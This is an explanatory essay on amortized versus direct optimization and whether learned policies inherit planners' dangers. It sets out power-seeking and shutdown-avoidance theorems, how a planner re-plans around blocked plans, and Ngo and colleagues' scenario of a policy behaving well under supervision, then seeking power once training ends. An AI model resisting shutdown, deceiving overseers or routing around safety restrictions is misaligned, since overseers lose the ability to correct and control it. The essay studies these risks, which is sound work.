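# Whether amortized policies inherit the dangers of the optimizers they approximate

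## Direct and amortized optimization

Optimization means finding the option that scores best on some measure, called the objective. Examples include finding the route with the shortest driving time or the chess move with the best chance of winning. Direct optimization starts from scratch on every new problem, trying out options, scoring each one against the objective and keeping the best. Amortized optimization instead trains a function, usually a neural network, on a large number of cases beforehand. The trained function then outputs an approximate solution to a new case in a single step, without searching. To amortize a cost is to spread it out, and here the computation used in training is spread over every later use of the function.

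Many of the classic arguments about dangerous AI concern direct optimizers, which search through possible actions for whatever best serves a goal and may find one that no designer would have accepted. People disagree about whether a network that has only learned to output what such a system would choose is equally dangerous. One side argues that it is, wherever it copies the system faithfully, because a harmful action does the same harm whether it comes from a search or from a network reproducing what it learned in training. The other side argues that a trained network stays close to what it has seen, so in an unfamiliar situation it will do something that resembles its past behavior, while a search might find something wholly new. On this view, the network also can't be expected to take a new goal and work out how to act on it.

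### The formal definitions

The standard account is that of Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*. Every problem has a context $x$, which varies from case to case, and a decision $y$, which the optimizer has to pick. For a walking robot, $x$ might be the current angles and speeds of its joints and $y$ the torques to apply to them. The objective $f(y; x)$ measures how bad decision $y$ is in context $x$. (Where more is better, as with a reward, a minus sign in front turns it into a cost.) Direct optimization computes

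$$y^*(x) = \arg\min_y f(y; x),$$

that is, the $y$ with the lowest cost for the given $x$. Since the answer changes with the context, $y^*$ is a function from contexts to solutions. A solver evaluates that function at one point at a time and pays the full price at each. An amortized method approximates the whole function at once with a model $\hat{y}_\theta(x)$, where $\theta$ stands for the adjustable parameters, such as the weights of a network. Training tunes $\theta$ so that the model does well on average over a distribution of contexts $p(x)$, the training distribution. A context that $p(x)$ never produces has no effect on that average, so training does nothing to correct a mistake there.

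The term "amortized" comes from statistics, where researchers used neural networks to speed up a kind of approximate inference. Amos points out that people working on reinforcement learning (training by reward) had been doing the same thing for years without calling it that.

Amos sorts the methods in two ways. One concerns the loss, the quantity that training pushes down. A regression loss compares the model's output with a solution that somebody has already computed:

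$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p(x)} \, \| y^*(x) - \hat{y}_\theta(x) \|^2 .$$

An objective loss dispenses with the solutions and scores the model's output directly:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p(x)} \, f(\hat{y}_\theta(x); x) .$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over contexts. Regression is stable and can learn from a solver that has searched widely, but it treats all errors of the same size alike, even if one ruins the outcome and another hardly matters. It also handles ties badly. If a car can pass an obstacle equally well on the left or the right, a model fitted by squared error to both solutions will average them and steer the car into the obstacle. The objective loss avoids both problems, but it requires access to $f$ and usually to its slope, and training can get stuck at a poor answer because the nearby answers are worse.

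The solutions for regression can also be very expensive. Nguyen, Bhagavathula and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Thrills*, needed 28,118 seconds to generate 7,000 high-quality solutions to a synthetic problem with 100 variables and 100 constraints, about four seconds apiece. Training the network on them took 190 seconds. At that rate the network has to answer some 7,000 new problems before it has repaid the cost of its education. On the same problem, a network trained on high-quality solutions reached a *lower* cost than the solver, −6.16 against −2.40, which sounds impossible until one looks at the constraints: the solver satisfied them almost exactly and the network broke them by a wide margin. Imitating good solutions did not transmit the conditions that made them good. (The remedy in *Cheap Thrills* is to start with regression onto a few rough, cheap solutions and then switch to the objective.)

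The other distinction is whether the model still uses the objective after training. A fully amortized model maps the context to an answer without using $f$. A semi-amortized model still uses $f$ at run time, typically by making a learned first guess and then improving it with $K$ steps of gradient descent on $f$. With $K = 0$ it is fully amortized, and as $K$ grows it increasingly resembles an ordinary solver with a good starting point.

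Pan, Castellano and colleagues (2026), in *Memory–Computation Tradeoffs in Semi Amortized Parametric Optimization*, work out how much stored experience can replace those steps in a simple system that keeps a table of solved cases, looks up the one nearest to the new context, and refines its solution for $K$ steps. If the objectives are smooth and strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point), a table whose size grows like $(\rho^K/\varepsilon)^d$ is enough to guarantee an error of at most $\varepsilon$ in every context. Here $d$ is the number of dimensions of the context and $\rho$, a number below 1, reflects how fast the refinement converges. With ten dimensions and no refinement, halving the permitted error multiplies that size by about a thousand. Their lower bound on the table size, which has $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ in place of $\varepsilon$, grows by a factor of 32. These figures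 do not carry over to neural networks, which interpolate far better than a lookup table, but a network still needs a great deal of coverage to be accurate in every context without any search at run time. *Learning inexact alternating minimization for convex problems with quadratic coupling* (2026) gives a practical example, a problem on which one-shot prediction did substantially worse than iterative methods.

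People accept this because amortized answers are so fast to compute. Amos timed a network that handled a batch of 1,024 inference problems in 0.4 milliseconds, where a standard optimizer took 8 seconds to reach the same quality. More precise timings put the ratio at about 25,000. For controlling a simulated humanoid, the ratio was about 1,000. Hardware accounts for part of such speed-ups. The networks in *Cheap Thrills* were more than 40,000 times faster than the solver when a graphics processor handled 2,000 problems together, and more than 100 times faster when an ordinary processor handled them one at a time.

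### A worked example

Let $f(y; x) = (y - x^2)^2$. This function is zero when $y = x^2$ and positive otherwise, so a search for its minimum over $y$ finds $x^2$ for any context $x$.

To amortize this, draw contexts uniformly between 0 and 1, solve each one, and fit a straight line to the solutions by least squares. The slope is the covariance of $x$ and $x^2$ divided by the variance of $x$, which is $(1/12)/(1/12) = 1$. The line must also pass through the averages, $1/2$ for $x$ and $1/3$ for $x^2$, so the intercept is $-1/6$. The best line is therefore $\hat{y}(x) = x - 1/6$. Between 0 and 1 it is never off by more than $1/6$, and it reaches that error only at the two ends. (Since $f$ is just the squared distance from the solution, the regression loss and the objective loss are the same thing here, and either would give this line.)

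| Context $x$ | Search | Fitted line | Fitted quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.17 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.83 | 1 |
| 3 | 9 | 2.83 | 9 |

At $x = 3$, well outside the training distribution, the search still returns 9, while the line returns 2.83. A quadratic fitted to the same solved cases would have recovered $x^2$ and returned 9. An amortized model's behavior outside its training distribution therefore depends not only on the training data but also on the family of functions the model belongs to, and on whether that family happens to match the pattern behind the solutions. For a large neural network, nobody can predict this behavior in advance by inspecting the formula.

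A semi-amortized method avoids this problem. It starts from the line's answer of 2.83 and takes gradient steps of size $1/4$, each of which halves the distance to the optimum. After ten steps the error is about 0.006. The refinement corrects the poor first guess because it uses $f$, which is as valid at 3 as it is at 0.5.

The amortization gap is how much higher the objective $f$ is at the learned answer than at the one direct optimization would have found, $f(\hat{y}_\theta(x); x) - f(y^*(x); x)$. For the line, the gap averages $1/180$ on the training distribution and is about 38 at $x = 3$. The term comes from work on variational autoencoders, networks that model images using a small set of hidden variables. Each image has its own probability distribution over those variables. One can optimize that distribution separately for each image or have an encoder network output it in one step.

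Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, did both and split the total shortfall into two gaps. The approximation gap remains even after optimizing for each image, because the permitted distributions (simple Gaussians, in the basic version) are too crude. The amortization gap is the further loss from using the encoder. On handwritten digits the two were about equal, at 1.43 and 1.34 nats (a unit of log-probability). On small color photographs the amortization gap was 37.5 nats and the approximation gap 14.8. Cremer and colleagues measured these gaps on training images, so unfamiliar inputs cannot explain them. On pictures of clothing, a bigger encoder cut the amortization gap from 4.2 nats to 3.1.

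A gap in $f$ isn't necessarily a loss in what people care about, because $f$ may be only a rough estimate of it. Amos mentions a model of protein families, by Sercu and colleagues, for which the amortized network found better parameters than the classical optimizer. Each family had only limited data, and the network learned from all the families together.

### Policies, planners and tree search

When the context is a situation and the decision is an action, the function from one to the other is called a policy. A policy can also give probabilities over actions instead of a single action. A planner is a direct optimizer that chooses actions by working out and comparing their consequences. Robots often use a planner called model predictive control, which uses a model of how the robot moves to find the sequence of actions with the lowest total cost over the next few moments. The robot carries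 out only the first action, then plans again from its new state. A planner has a policy too, because it produces an action in every situation. A network that gave the same action as the planner in every situation would have the same policy and differ only in how it computed the action.

The usual planner for board games is Monte Carlo tree search. Starting from the current position, the program builds a tree of possible moves and replies over many short rounds. In each round it follows a path down the tree, preferring moves that have done well so far but sometimes choosing ones it has rarely tried. At the end of the path it adds a new position and estimates how good it is, either by playing random moves to the end of the game (hence "Monte Carlo") or by using a neural network. It then uses the estimate to update the running average for every move on the path. After hundreds or thousands of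 rounds, it plays the move it has explored most. More computing time allows more rounds and so a deeper search.

Tree search can plan a strong move from one position, but as *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) notes, it learns nothing that carries over to other positions. What a network learns does carry over. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) combined the two for the board game Hex. A slow tree search acts as the expert, and a fast network is the apprentice that imitates its moves. The improved network then guides the next round of search, which gives the apprentice better moves to imitate. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength at chess, Go and shogi, works similarly. It trains its network to predict both the outcome of the game and the moves that its own tree search prefers.

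In imitation learning, a student policy learns to reproduce the choices of another system, the teacher. The simplest form, behavioral cloning, fits the student to recorded pairs of situations and the teacher's actions in them. In Amos's scheme, this is amortization with a regression loss, where the teacher's action takes the place of $y^*(x)$.

### Millidge's contrast

Beren Millidge brought this vocabulary into discussions of AI safety. Millidge (2022), in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation*, classifies tree search as direct optimization, along with AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every computable hypothesis about its surroundings and picks the action with the highest expected reward. He classifies nearly everything else in current machine learning as amortized, including language models and "model-free" reinforcement learning, which trains a policy by reward without any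 planning. The two approaches need different resources. A chess program based on tree search needs the rules and a lot of computing power, whereas an amortized player would need to train on millions of games.

Millidge compares the two kinds of optimizer given unlimited computing power. A direct optimizer would find the optimum. An amortized optimizer would reach the best possible posterior over solutions given its data, meaning the probabilities that an ideal reasoner would assign to each candidate solution after seeing the training cases. This difference is narrower than it sounds. In the example above, the training cases are optimal, so the ideal learner and the search agree between 0 and 1. They differ outside the range of the data, as at $x = 3$, or where the solutions in the data were not optimal. One reader also objected that computing power can be used to generate more data, and that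 enough data would cover situations that a smaller dataset leaves out.

Readers also found mistakes in the formulas, though none affects the distinction between direct and amortized optimization. An early version maximized a divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) that it should have minimized. The formula for direct optimization compared a distribution over the unknown $\theta$ with a joint distribution over $x$ and $\theta$, and a reader proposed using the posterior, $p(\theta \mid x)$, instead. That change is mostly cosmetic, because for a given $x$ the two versions differ by a constant and are minimized by the same distribution. The formula for amortized optimization solved for the network's parameters but labeled them as the solution to the problem. The reader's replacement amounts to Amos's definition, which chooses the parameters with the lowest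 average loss over a dataset of solved cases and then evaluates the resulting function.

Many systems combine direct and amortized optimization. AlphaZero searches as it plays, using a trained network to suggest moves and evaluate positions. Millidge thinks people work similarly, acting mostly on habit but planning when a task is new and important. *Beren's “Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation”*, a reader's summary of his post, treats the two methods as ends of a spectrum. Millidge expected the first very capable general systems to be mainly amortized hybrids and thought they would probably be safer than pure planners, though he acknowledged that a network might learn to search internally.

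### What a policy learns from

The term "amortized policy" covers systems with quite different origins, and how far the worry about copying applies to a policy depends on the kind of training signal it had.

Some policies learn from a planner's choices. AlphaZero's network is one, and so are robot controllers trained with guided policy search, in which an optimizer first works out good movements and a network then learns to reproduce them. These networks are literally trained to copy a direct optimizer's recorded choices, including any extreme ones.

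Other policies learn from a reward signal instead of a teacher. In a common family of methods, one network estimates $Q(x, u)$, the total future reward to expect after taking action $u$ in situation $x$, and training adjusts the policy to choose actions with higher estimates. Amos classes this as amortization with an objective loss, because the policy approximates the action that would maximize $Q$. A planner may never have computed that action. How closely the policy matches such an optimizer depends on what it tried during training and on how good the estimates were.

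Still others learn from human choices, as when a driving system imitates recorded drivers or a language model learns to predict the next word of human text. Amos warns that behavioral cloning does not assume any knowledge of the expert's objective, which matters most when the experts are people. A planner's objective can be looked up, but people may have no single objective, and the student picks up their habits and restraint along with their skill. There is also no $f$ against which to check the student's answers. An engineer who has amortized a power-grid problem, by contrast, can test each output against the original objective and constraints and fall back on a slow solver when it fails, a safeguard that Amos recommends for unfamiliar inputs.

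Many systems have more than one of these origins. Developers usually train a language model on human text first and then apply reinforcement learning, so some of its behavior comes from what people wrote and some from what was rewarded.

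## Three dangers of an optimizer

People who call a planner dangerous may mean any of three things. It can choose an extreme action because its objective leaves out something that matters. It can seek power, because power helps with almost any objective. And when it meets an obstacle, it can re-plan and behave in a way nobody has seen from it before. A network that copies the planner might inherit one of these dangers without the others.

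### Extreme solutions

Suppose a planner has to divide 10 units of water between a farm and a river. Its objective counts only the harvest, which grows as the square root of the farm's water. The planner sends all 10 units to the farm, because leaving any in the river would reduce the harvest, and the river runs dry. If the river matters as much as the harvest, and its health also grows as the square root of its water, the best division is 5 and 5. That division has a total value of about 4.47, compared with 3.16 for the planner's choice.

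Including the river in the objective does not necessarily protect it. If the objective gives the river a tenth of its proper weight, the river gets about 0.1 units. The harm also depends on the available options. If the valves could only give the farm between 4 and 6 units, the river would lose only one unit under the same flawed objective.

In 2015, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares built a formal model of this, which the philosopher David Thorstad explains in a critical review, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). Their "Bit Universe" has regions of bits, and each bit is usable, spent or ruined. An agent can ruin a usable bit in any region to gain a unit of energy, then use that unit to restore a spent bit in another. It maximizes the number of usable bits, weighted by region, so it ruins bits in a region with zero weight to restore bits in regions with positive weight. It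 also ruins bits in a region with a weight of 0.4 if it can restore bits in one with a weight of 1, because each exchange raises the total by 0.6. The agent continues until it runs out of usable bits to ruin or spent bits to restore.

Thorstad replies that the designers set the weights, so they can give the region where people live a high weight, and resources will flow into it. They could also cap how much value the agent can get from any region, or make it averse to risk. These remedies are reasonable for the Bit Universe, where all the regions are known in advance, but they help less when the designers have overlooked something, such as the river.

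The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines an AI system that has to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumors so that it can test many drugs at once. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, doubts that a very capable system would interpret its instructions so crudely. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer with this one aim, and it refused to infect anyone. So GPT-4o can classify the plan as wrong, but its refusal is weaker evidence about a search that scores plans only by how long they take, because moral knowledge affects such a search only if it affects the score.

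Extreme solutions don't require a planner, either. Thorstad also mentions an agent that learned to put a bucket over its head when researchers rewarded it for having few visibly dry tomatoes.

### Power-seeking

Money, computing power and simply staying switched on are useful for so many purposes that a capable planner might pursue them whatever its objective. This idea is known as instrumental convergence. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave it a mathematical form. (Critics usually cite the conference version of 2021.)

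A small decision problem shows the reasoning. From the starting state, an agent can go either to end state A or to a hub, from which it must move on to one of three other end states, B, C or D. Once it reaches an end state, it stays there forever. Every state has a reward, drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. The agent maximizes its average reward over an endless future, so only the end state's reward matters. Each of the four end states is equally likely to have the highest reward, so going to A is optimal one time in four and going to the hub is optimal three times in four.

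The advantage shrinks if the agent is impatient. Let the discount rate $\gamma$ be the value of a reward one step later relative to the same reward now. If rewards are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the chance that the hub is optimal is $1/2 + \gamma/4$. An agent that cares only about the next step ($\gamma = 0$) is equally likely to prefer A or the hub. For an agent that looks very far ahead ($\gamma$ close to 1), the chance that the hub is optimal approaches $3/4$.

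Turner and colleagues define the power of a state $s$ as

$$\text{POWER}(s, \gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma} \, \mathbb{E}_R \left[ V^*_R(s, \gamma) - R(s) \right].$$

Here $R$ is a reward function, $V^*_R(s, \gamma)$ is the highest total discounted reward the agent can collect starting from $s$, and $\mathbb{E}_R$ averages over possible reward functions. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent is already in $s$ and can't affect that reward. The fraction in front converts the total into something like an average per step. With uniform rewards, A has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw, and the hub has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws. Power in this sense is the ability to achieve a range of goals, not necessarily power over anyone.

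The theorem itself does not depend on independent draws. Take any four different rewards, say 10, 5, 2 and 0. There are 24 ways to assign them to the end states. The 10 lands on A in 6 of them and behind the hub in the other 18. Turner and colleagues make this kind of comparison for every possible set of rewards, and when they write that "most" reward functions favor an action, they are counting such rearrangements. If one action leads to a set of long-run outcomes that contains a relabeled copy of what another action leads to, then at least as many rearrangements favor the larger set as favor the smaller. (For agents that discount the future, they need a stricter symmetry, which the hub example lacks because the hub delays its end states by one step.)

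Such models usually represent shutdown as an end state like A, from which the agent can reach no other state, so for most reward functions the best policy in the long run is to avoid it. In Pac-Man, where touching a ghost ends the game, most reward functions favor dodging the ghost, even though hardly any of them resemble the game's actual scoring.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their results cover only optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe. They conjecture, but do not prove, that such policies would tend to gather resources at other agents' expense. They also point out that designers try to choose good reward functions instead of picking them at random.

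### Retargetability

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that the important assumption in the theorem about optimal policies is retargetability rather than optimality. A decision-maker is retargetable if changing some parameter, such as the reward function, redirects its decision to a different outcome. This makes the theorem more relevant to real systems, which are rarely optimal.

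The table compares several decision rules in the hub example, using all 24 assignments of the rewards 10, 5, 2 and 0. It shows how often each rule is more likely to end up at A, and how often it is more likely to end up at one of the states behind the hub. The satisficer settles for "good enough", here by choosing at random among the end states worth at least 4.

| Rule | A more likely | Hub more likely | Equally likely |
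|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the best end state | 6 | 18 | 0 |
| Pick the worst end state | 6 | 18 | 0 |
| Satisficer | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Pick an end state at random | 0 | 24 | 0 |
| Always pick A | 24 | 0 | 0 |

Only the last rule, which Turner and Tadepalli call "stubborn", escapes the tendency, because no change in the rewards can redirect it. Their main theorem applies to rules for which every parameter setting that leads to a choice from a small set of outcomes has $n$ rearrangements that lead to a choice from a large set instead. If those rearrangements are all distinct, settings of the second kind are at least $n$ times as common as settings of the first. In the hub example, $n$ is 3 for a rule that picks the best end state. The earlier theorem guaranteed only a ratio of at least 1. Turner and Tadepalli also prove that any rule whose choices depend only on the expected utility of the outcomes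 is retargetable, which covers satisficers as well as maximizers.

The parameter's effect depends greatly on whether it redirects the agent's *actions* or their *consequences*. Turner and Tadepalli use the adventure game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player has five possible opening moves. Suppose every move except climbing down a ladder is fatal. An agent that values each move for its own sake will tend to choose one of the four fatal ones, because they outnumber the safe one, and die. An agent that values the rooms it could end up in will tend to climb down, because nearly all of the rooms lie that way. Retargetability over actions can therefore produce the opposite of power-seeking.

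Turner and Tadepalli extend the argument to training. For a simple learner that tries the five opening moves and keeps whichever seems to give the most reward, they prove fourfold retargetability away from any one move. For more complex learners, their reasoning is only semi-formal. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, cannot get out of the game's first room, so no choice of rewards for the game's items can train it to leave. A hypothetical second algorithm can explore three more rooms. The first room contains a key and the others contain a sword. If training produces a policy that stays in the first room, the key must carry a higher reward than the sword, and swapping the two rewards will produce a policy that leaves. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training algorithms will generally be more retargetable, because such algorithms can find more of the available outcomes.

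In these examples, the *training process* is retargetable, while the power-seeking appears in the policy it produces. A finished network may no longer have a reward setting to change. In that case, the theorem concerns which network training would have produced under other rewards. It does not address whether anyone can give the finished network a new goal.

### Goals compatible with training

The counts in the theorems so far include all rearrangements of the rewards, even many that training would have ruled out. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, assume that the agent learned some goal, which they represent as a reward function. They count only goals in the training-compatible set, which are those for which the agent's actions in training would have been optimal.

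One example comes from the game CoinRun. During training, the coin always sat at the end of the level, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" both fit the agent's experience. When researchers moved the coin, the trained agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new state, from which it can either shut down or carry on, but can't return to any state it saw in training. Because training never visited the states ahead, it left their rewards open, and they can be rearranged without leaving the compatible set. Shutdown gives its reward only once, whereas the agent can visit some other states repeatedly. So if shutting down is optimal for some goal, swapping the shutdown reward with that of one such state makes carrying on optimal, provided the agent is patient enough. With $n$ states of this kind, at least $n/(n+1)$ of the compatible goals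 favor avoiding shutdown, which is 90% for nine states.

The most doubtful assumption is that training picks a goal uniformly at random from the compatible set. Krakovna and Kramar list it among their simplifications, along with the assumptions that the agent learns a goal at all and that rewards are never negative.

### Objections and replies

Thorstad's 2026 paper raises three objections, aimed mainly at Turner and colleagues. The first is that the theorems are too weak to support the argument for catastrophe. Keeping options open is far from disempowering humanity. Even an agent that wants to be well placed to save the whales is seeking power in Turner's sense. Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his aims, yet he would not rob a bank. He also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people might close off options, since it leaves fewer agents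 to interact with.

Thorstad also argues that the threat would be easy to remove. In what he calls the Dreamland Problem, designers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states that the agent can move among but never leave, each standing for something like counting sheep. In the hub example, one could replace A with an entrance to ten such end states. There would then be 13 end states, and the best would be one of these ten 10 times in 13, or about 77% of the time. The same counting argument would therefore predict that most agents choose to count sheep. A defender might answer that a sophisticated agent would see little difference between one sheep-counting state and another. If it valued all ten equally, the hub would again be the better choice three times in four. But then the number of states no longer settles the matter, because the result depends on which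 differences the agent cares about, and the theorem takes those as given.

Thorstad's remaining objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, and what it would do with those values swapped around tells us little. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone with those numbers reversed would rob her, but given how people acquire their values, it doesn't follow that Thorstad came close to being that person. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of things he could do would greatly increase the number of criminal rearrangements of his values without making him any more likely to turn out a criminal. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override of AI systems, similarly argues that the theorems describe tendencies across possible objectives and establish no facts about any particular agent.

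Turner has since become one of the sharper critics of this line of work. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), he describes two of his own papers as irrelevant counting arguments. One of his complaints is about the word "reward". In modern reinforcement learning, the reward controls how strongly each experience changes the network. The network does not necessarily end up trying to get reward, so a theorem about the best policy for a reward function may not describe the policy that training produces.

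Turner also objects to predicting what training will produce by counting the possibilities that fit the data. Researchers trained a network on 992 problems in four-digit addition, out of 100 million possible ones. Such networks generalize to new problems, even though almost all the functions that fit those 992 answers are wrong nearly everywhere else. Someone relying on a counting argument would have expected the network to fail. Training evidently does not draw evenly from everything that fits the data, and there is no obvious reason to expect it to draw evenly from the goals that fit. This weakens Krakovna and Kramar's conclusion more than it weakens the earlier theorems, which are not about how likely training is to produce each goal. Turner still worries about people who deliberately build AI agents and give them large-scale tasks.

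Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) gives the fullest reply to Thorstad and Gallow. It drops the assumption that agents add up rewards over time and considers any agent that maximizes expected utility, with utilities drawn at random in a way that favors no outcome over another. Such an agent is more likely to take one option over another if the first makes available every prospect the second does, plus some others. If the first option expands what the agent can achieve in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent is practically certain to take it and will even accept a small risk of a bad outcome to get it. Survival fits this pattern, since an agent that is still running could usually bring about whatever would have happened without it by doing nothing.

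Most real choices, however, add some options and remove others, and for these Tarsney's results are weaker. Suppose one option gives probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 for three outcomes. The alternative is a choice between two gambles, with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 or of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. The alternative contains a relabeled copy of the first option plus an extra gamble, which makes it look more powerful. An agent still prefers it only if it likes the second outcome better than the first, which is as likely as not. The extra gamble doesn't change this, because any agent that wants it would already prefer the alternative without it.

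Tarsney concludes that power is a convergent goal in a limited sense, and that knowing this often doesn't help predict what an agent will do. It helps more when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, because an agent that could bring about anything would have every option available from any other position. He presents convergence as a default tendency that becomes a danger only if developers can't be confident that training has removed it. This only partly answers Thorstad's complaint about swapped values, because it doesn't settle how hard the tendency is to remove. The theorems are good evidence that a planner with an arbitrary goal would often seek power, but poor evidence about how often training produces such goals.

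### Re-planning

A planner chooses its actions based on its current situation, so a long record of harmless behavior may be of little help in predicting what it will do next. For example, a delivery robot might take the same corridor every day for three years, until one morning the door at the end is locked. If its model of the building includes a fire exit, a search will find that exit, even though the robot has never used it. This ability is much of what makes planners useful, but it also lets them get around safety measures, because a well-meant restriction affects the search in the same way as a locked door, by making one plan unworkable.

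Suppose a planner has three plans, which score 10, 9 and 6 on its objective, and people would object to the first two. If they see the planner carrying out the first plan and block that plan, it switches to the second, which they may never have thought of. They get the acceptable plan only after they block every objectionable plan that scores higher. Blocking them all is easy when there are three plans, but a capable planner might have millions.

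A system can also go wrong in a new situation without re-planning. The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin was repeating behavior that no longer worked. Thorstad describes a similar agent, trained to open chests with keys, that kept collecting keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. Someone who had watched these agents in training could have guessed at both failures. A planner's dangerous behavior, however, need not resemble anything it has done before, so even a careful observer may have no basis for predicting it.

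In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), Richard Ngo and colleagues describe a case that combines re-planning with power-seeking. They argue that a policy with bad goals might behave well as long as it expects supervisors to penalize bad behavior. Once it detected that training was over, it would seek power more directly, "possibly via novel strategies". Their argument is about trained policies, and it assumes that such a policy has learned to predict how people will respond to its actions.

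### What each danger requires of a system

A system needs no special ability to carry out an extreme action. Some process has to find the action, but that can happen during training or inside a teacher. In the water example, a device that always opened the farm's valve fully would dry up the river as thoroughly as the planner.

Power-seeking can require just as little of a system if it means a particular act. A policy could disable an off switch out of habit if training had taught it to do so in that situation. The general tendency in the theorems requires more, because outcomes have to influence the choice, either when the system acts or when training shapes it. To seek power somewhere unfamiliar, the system must also be able to tell which actions there would keep its options open. Krakovna and Kramar build in this ability by assuming that the agent acts optimally for its learned goal in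 a state it has never visited. Joseph Carlsmith makes the requirement explicit in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), where he expects power-seeking incentives to show up in systems that engage in "strategically aware agentic planning" in pursuit of problematic objectives.

Of the three dangers, re-planning requires the most from a system, which needs a way to predict, while it is running, what untried actions would lead to and a standard for comparing the results. A tree search has both, while a table that lists one action for each situation has neither. A network trained to copy the search has them only if it learned them along with the moves.

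## The argument that a faithful copy is as dangerous as its planner

Some harmful choices need no planning at the moment of action, so a network could learn them by copying a planner. In a comment on Millidge's post, Edoardo Pona wrote that if "the unwanted solutions that would be generated by a direct optimiser" get into the dataset, "the amortised agent will learn to produce them". Pona was objecting that unlimited computing power could be used to generate more data, which would eventually include the bad outcomes unless something kept them out.

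Millidge's case for the safety of amortized systems has the same structure. He expected more computing power to make such a system safer if its data gave little probability to unsafe outcomes, because the system would reproduce the data more exactly. By the same reasoning, if the data contain a planner's harmful choices, a better copy is more dangerous.

### From a faithful copy to a probability of harm

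A precise version of the argument has three premises:

1. In some class of situations, the planner brings about a harmful event with probability $p$.
2. In that class, the copy's distribution over whole courses of action is within total variation distance $e$ of the planner's.
3. Whether the harm occurs depends on the actions taken, not on how the system computed them.

It follows that the copy causes the event with probability at least $p - e$.

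A course of action here means everything that happens in one run, from the first situation and action to the last. Because the planner or its surroundings may involve chance, each system has a probability distribution over such courses, $P$ for the planner and $Q$ for the copy. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event $E$:

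$$\text{TV}(P, Q) = \max_E |P(E) - Q(E)| = \frac{1}{2} \sum_\tau |P(\tau) - Q(\tau)|,$$

where $\tau$ runs over the individual courses of action. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common. Suppose a planner disables an alarm in 30% of runs, waits in 50% and asks for help in 20%, while the copy's figures are 22%, 55% and 23%. The differences are 0.08, 0.05 and 0.03, and half their sum is 0.08.

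Harm is the same event $E$ for both systems (the third premise), and $P(E)$ and $Q(E)$ differ by at most $e$ (the second). Since $P(E) = p$, the copy's risk $Q(E)$ is at least $p - e$. It is also at most $p + e$, so a close copy of a safe teacher is nearly as safe as the teacher. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, call the equivalent statement about rewards trivial. Any disagreement has to be about the premises, above all the size of $e$.

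Developers usually measure how often a copy picks a different action from the planner in a single situation, not over a whole run. To get from one to the other, imagine running the planner and checking at each step what the copy would have done. Until the first disagreement, the copy would have been in exactly the same situations as the planner. If they disagree in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the situations the planner visits, the chance of at least one disagreement in $H$ steps is at most $H\varepsilon$, and $e$ cannot be larger than that. (For policies that randomize, $\varepsilon$ is the average total variation distance between their action probabilities.)

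If a planner does harm in 30% of runs and its copy has an error of 0.1% per step over 100 steps, then $e$ is at most $100 \times 0.001 = 0.10$, and the copy's risk of harm is at least $0.30 - 0.10 = 0.20$.

That figure is a worst case, in which every disagreement prevents harm that the run would otherwise have caused. If disagreements were equally likely in harmful and harmless runs, the copy would keep more of the risk, even if every disagreement in a harmful run prevented the harm. The last column of the table shows the risk in this case, $0.30 \times 0.999^H$.

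| Steps until the harm | Largest possible $e$ | Guaranteed risk | Risk if errors are unrelated to harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.29 | 0.297 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.271 |
| 300 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.222 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.110 |

The copy has to match the planner only until the harm is done. If the planner does its damage at step 10 of a long run, the copy's errors after that step don't matter. The argument is therefore much stronger for a harmful act that is over quickly than for a scheme that takes a thousand correct steps. Even for the scheme, a bound that guarantees a minimum risk of zero is uninformative, because the actual risk could be 11%, as in the table, or 30%.

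The third premise is hard to dispute for physical effects, since a river runs dry whatever opened the valve. But the way a system computes its actions can affect what people do about them. An engineer can read a tree search's planned moves from the tree and stop the program before the first one, but a network that outputs one action at a time provides no such plan. A copy also takes much less computation to run, so people may use it more. If they use the copy in the example twice as often as they would have used the planner, they can expect it to cause at least 40 harmful events, compared with 30 from the planner.

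### The look-up table

In the limiting case, $e$ is zero. Suppose someone runs the planner in every situation of the class and records its choice in a table, or its probabilities if it randomizes. A simple device then looks up the current situation and acts on the entry. The device has no objective, no model of the world and no search, but it causes the harm with probability exactly $p$, so removing the search from a system doesn't make it safe.

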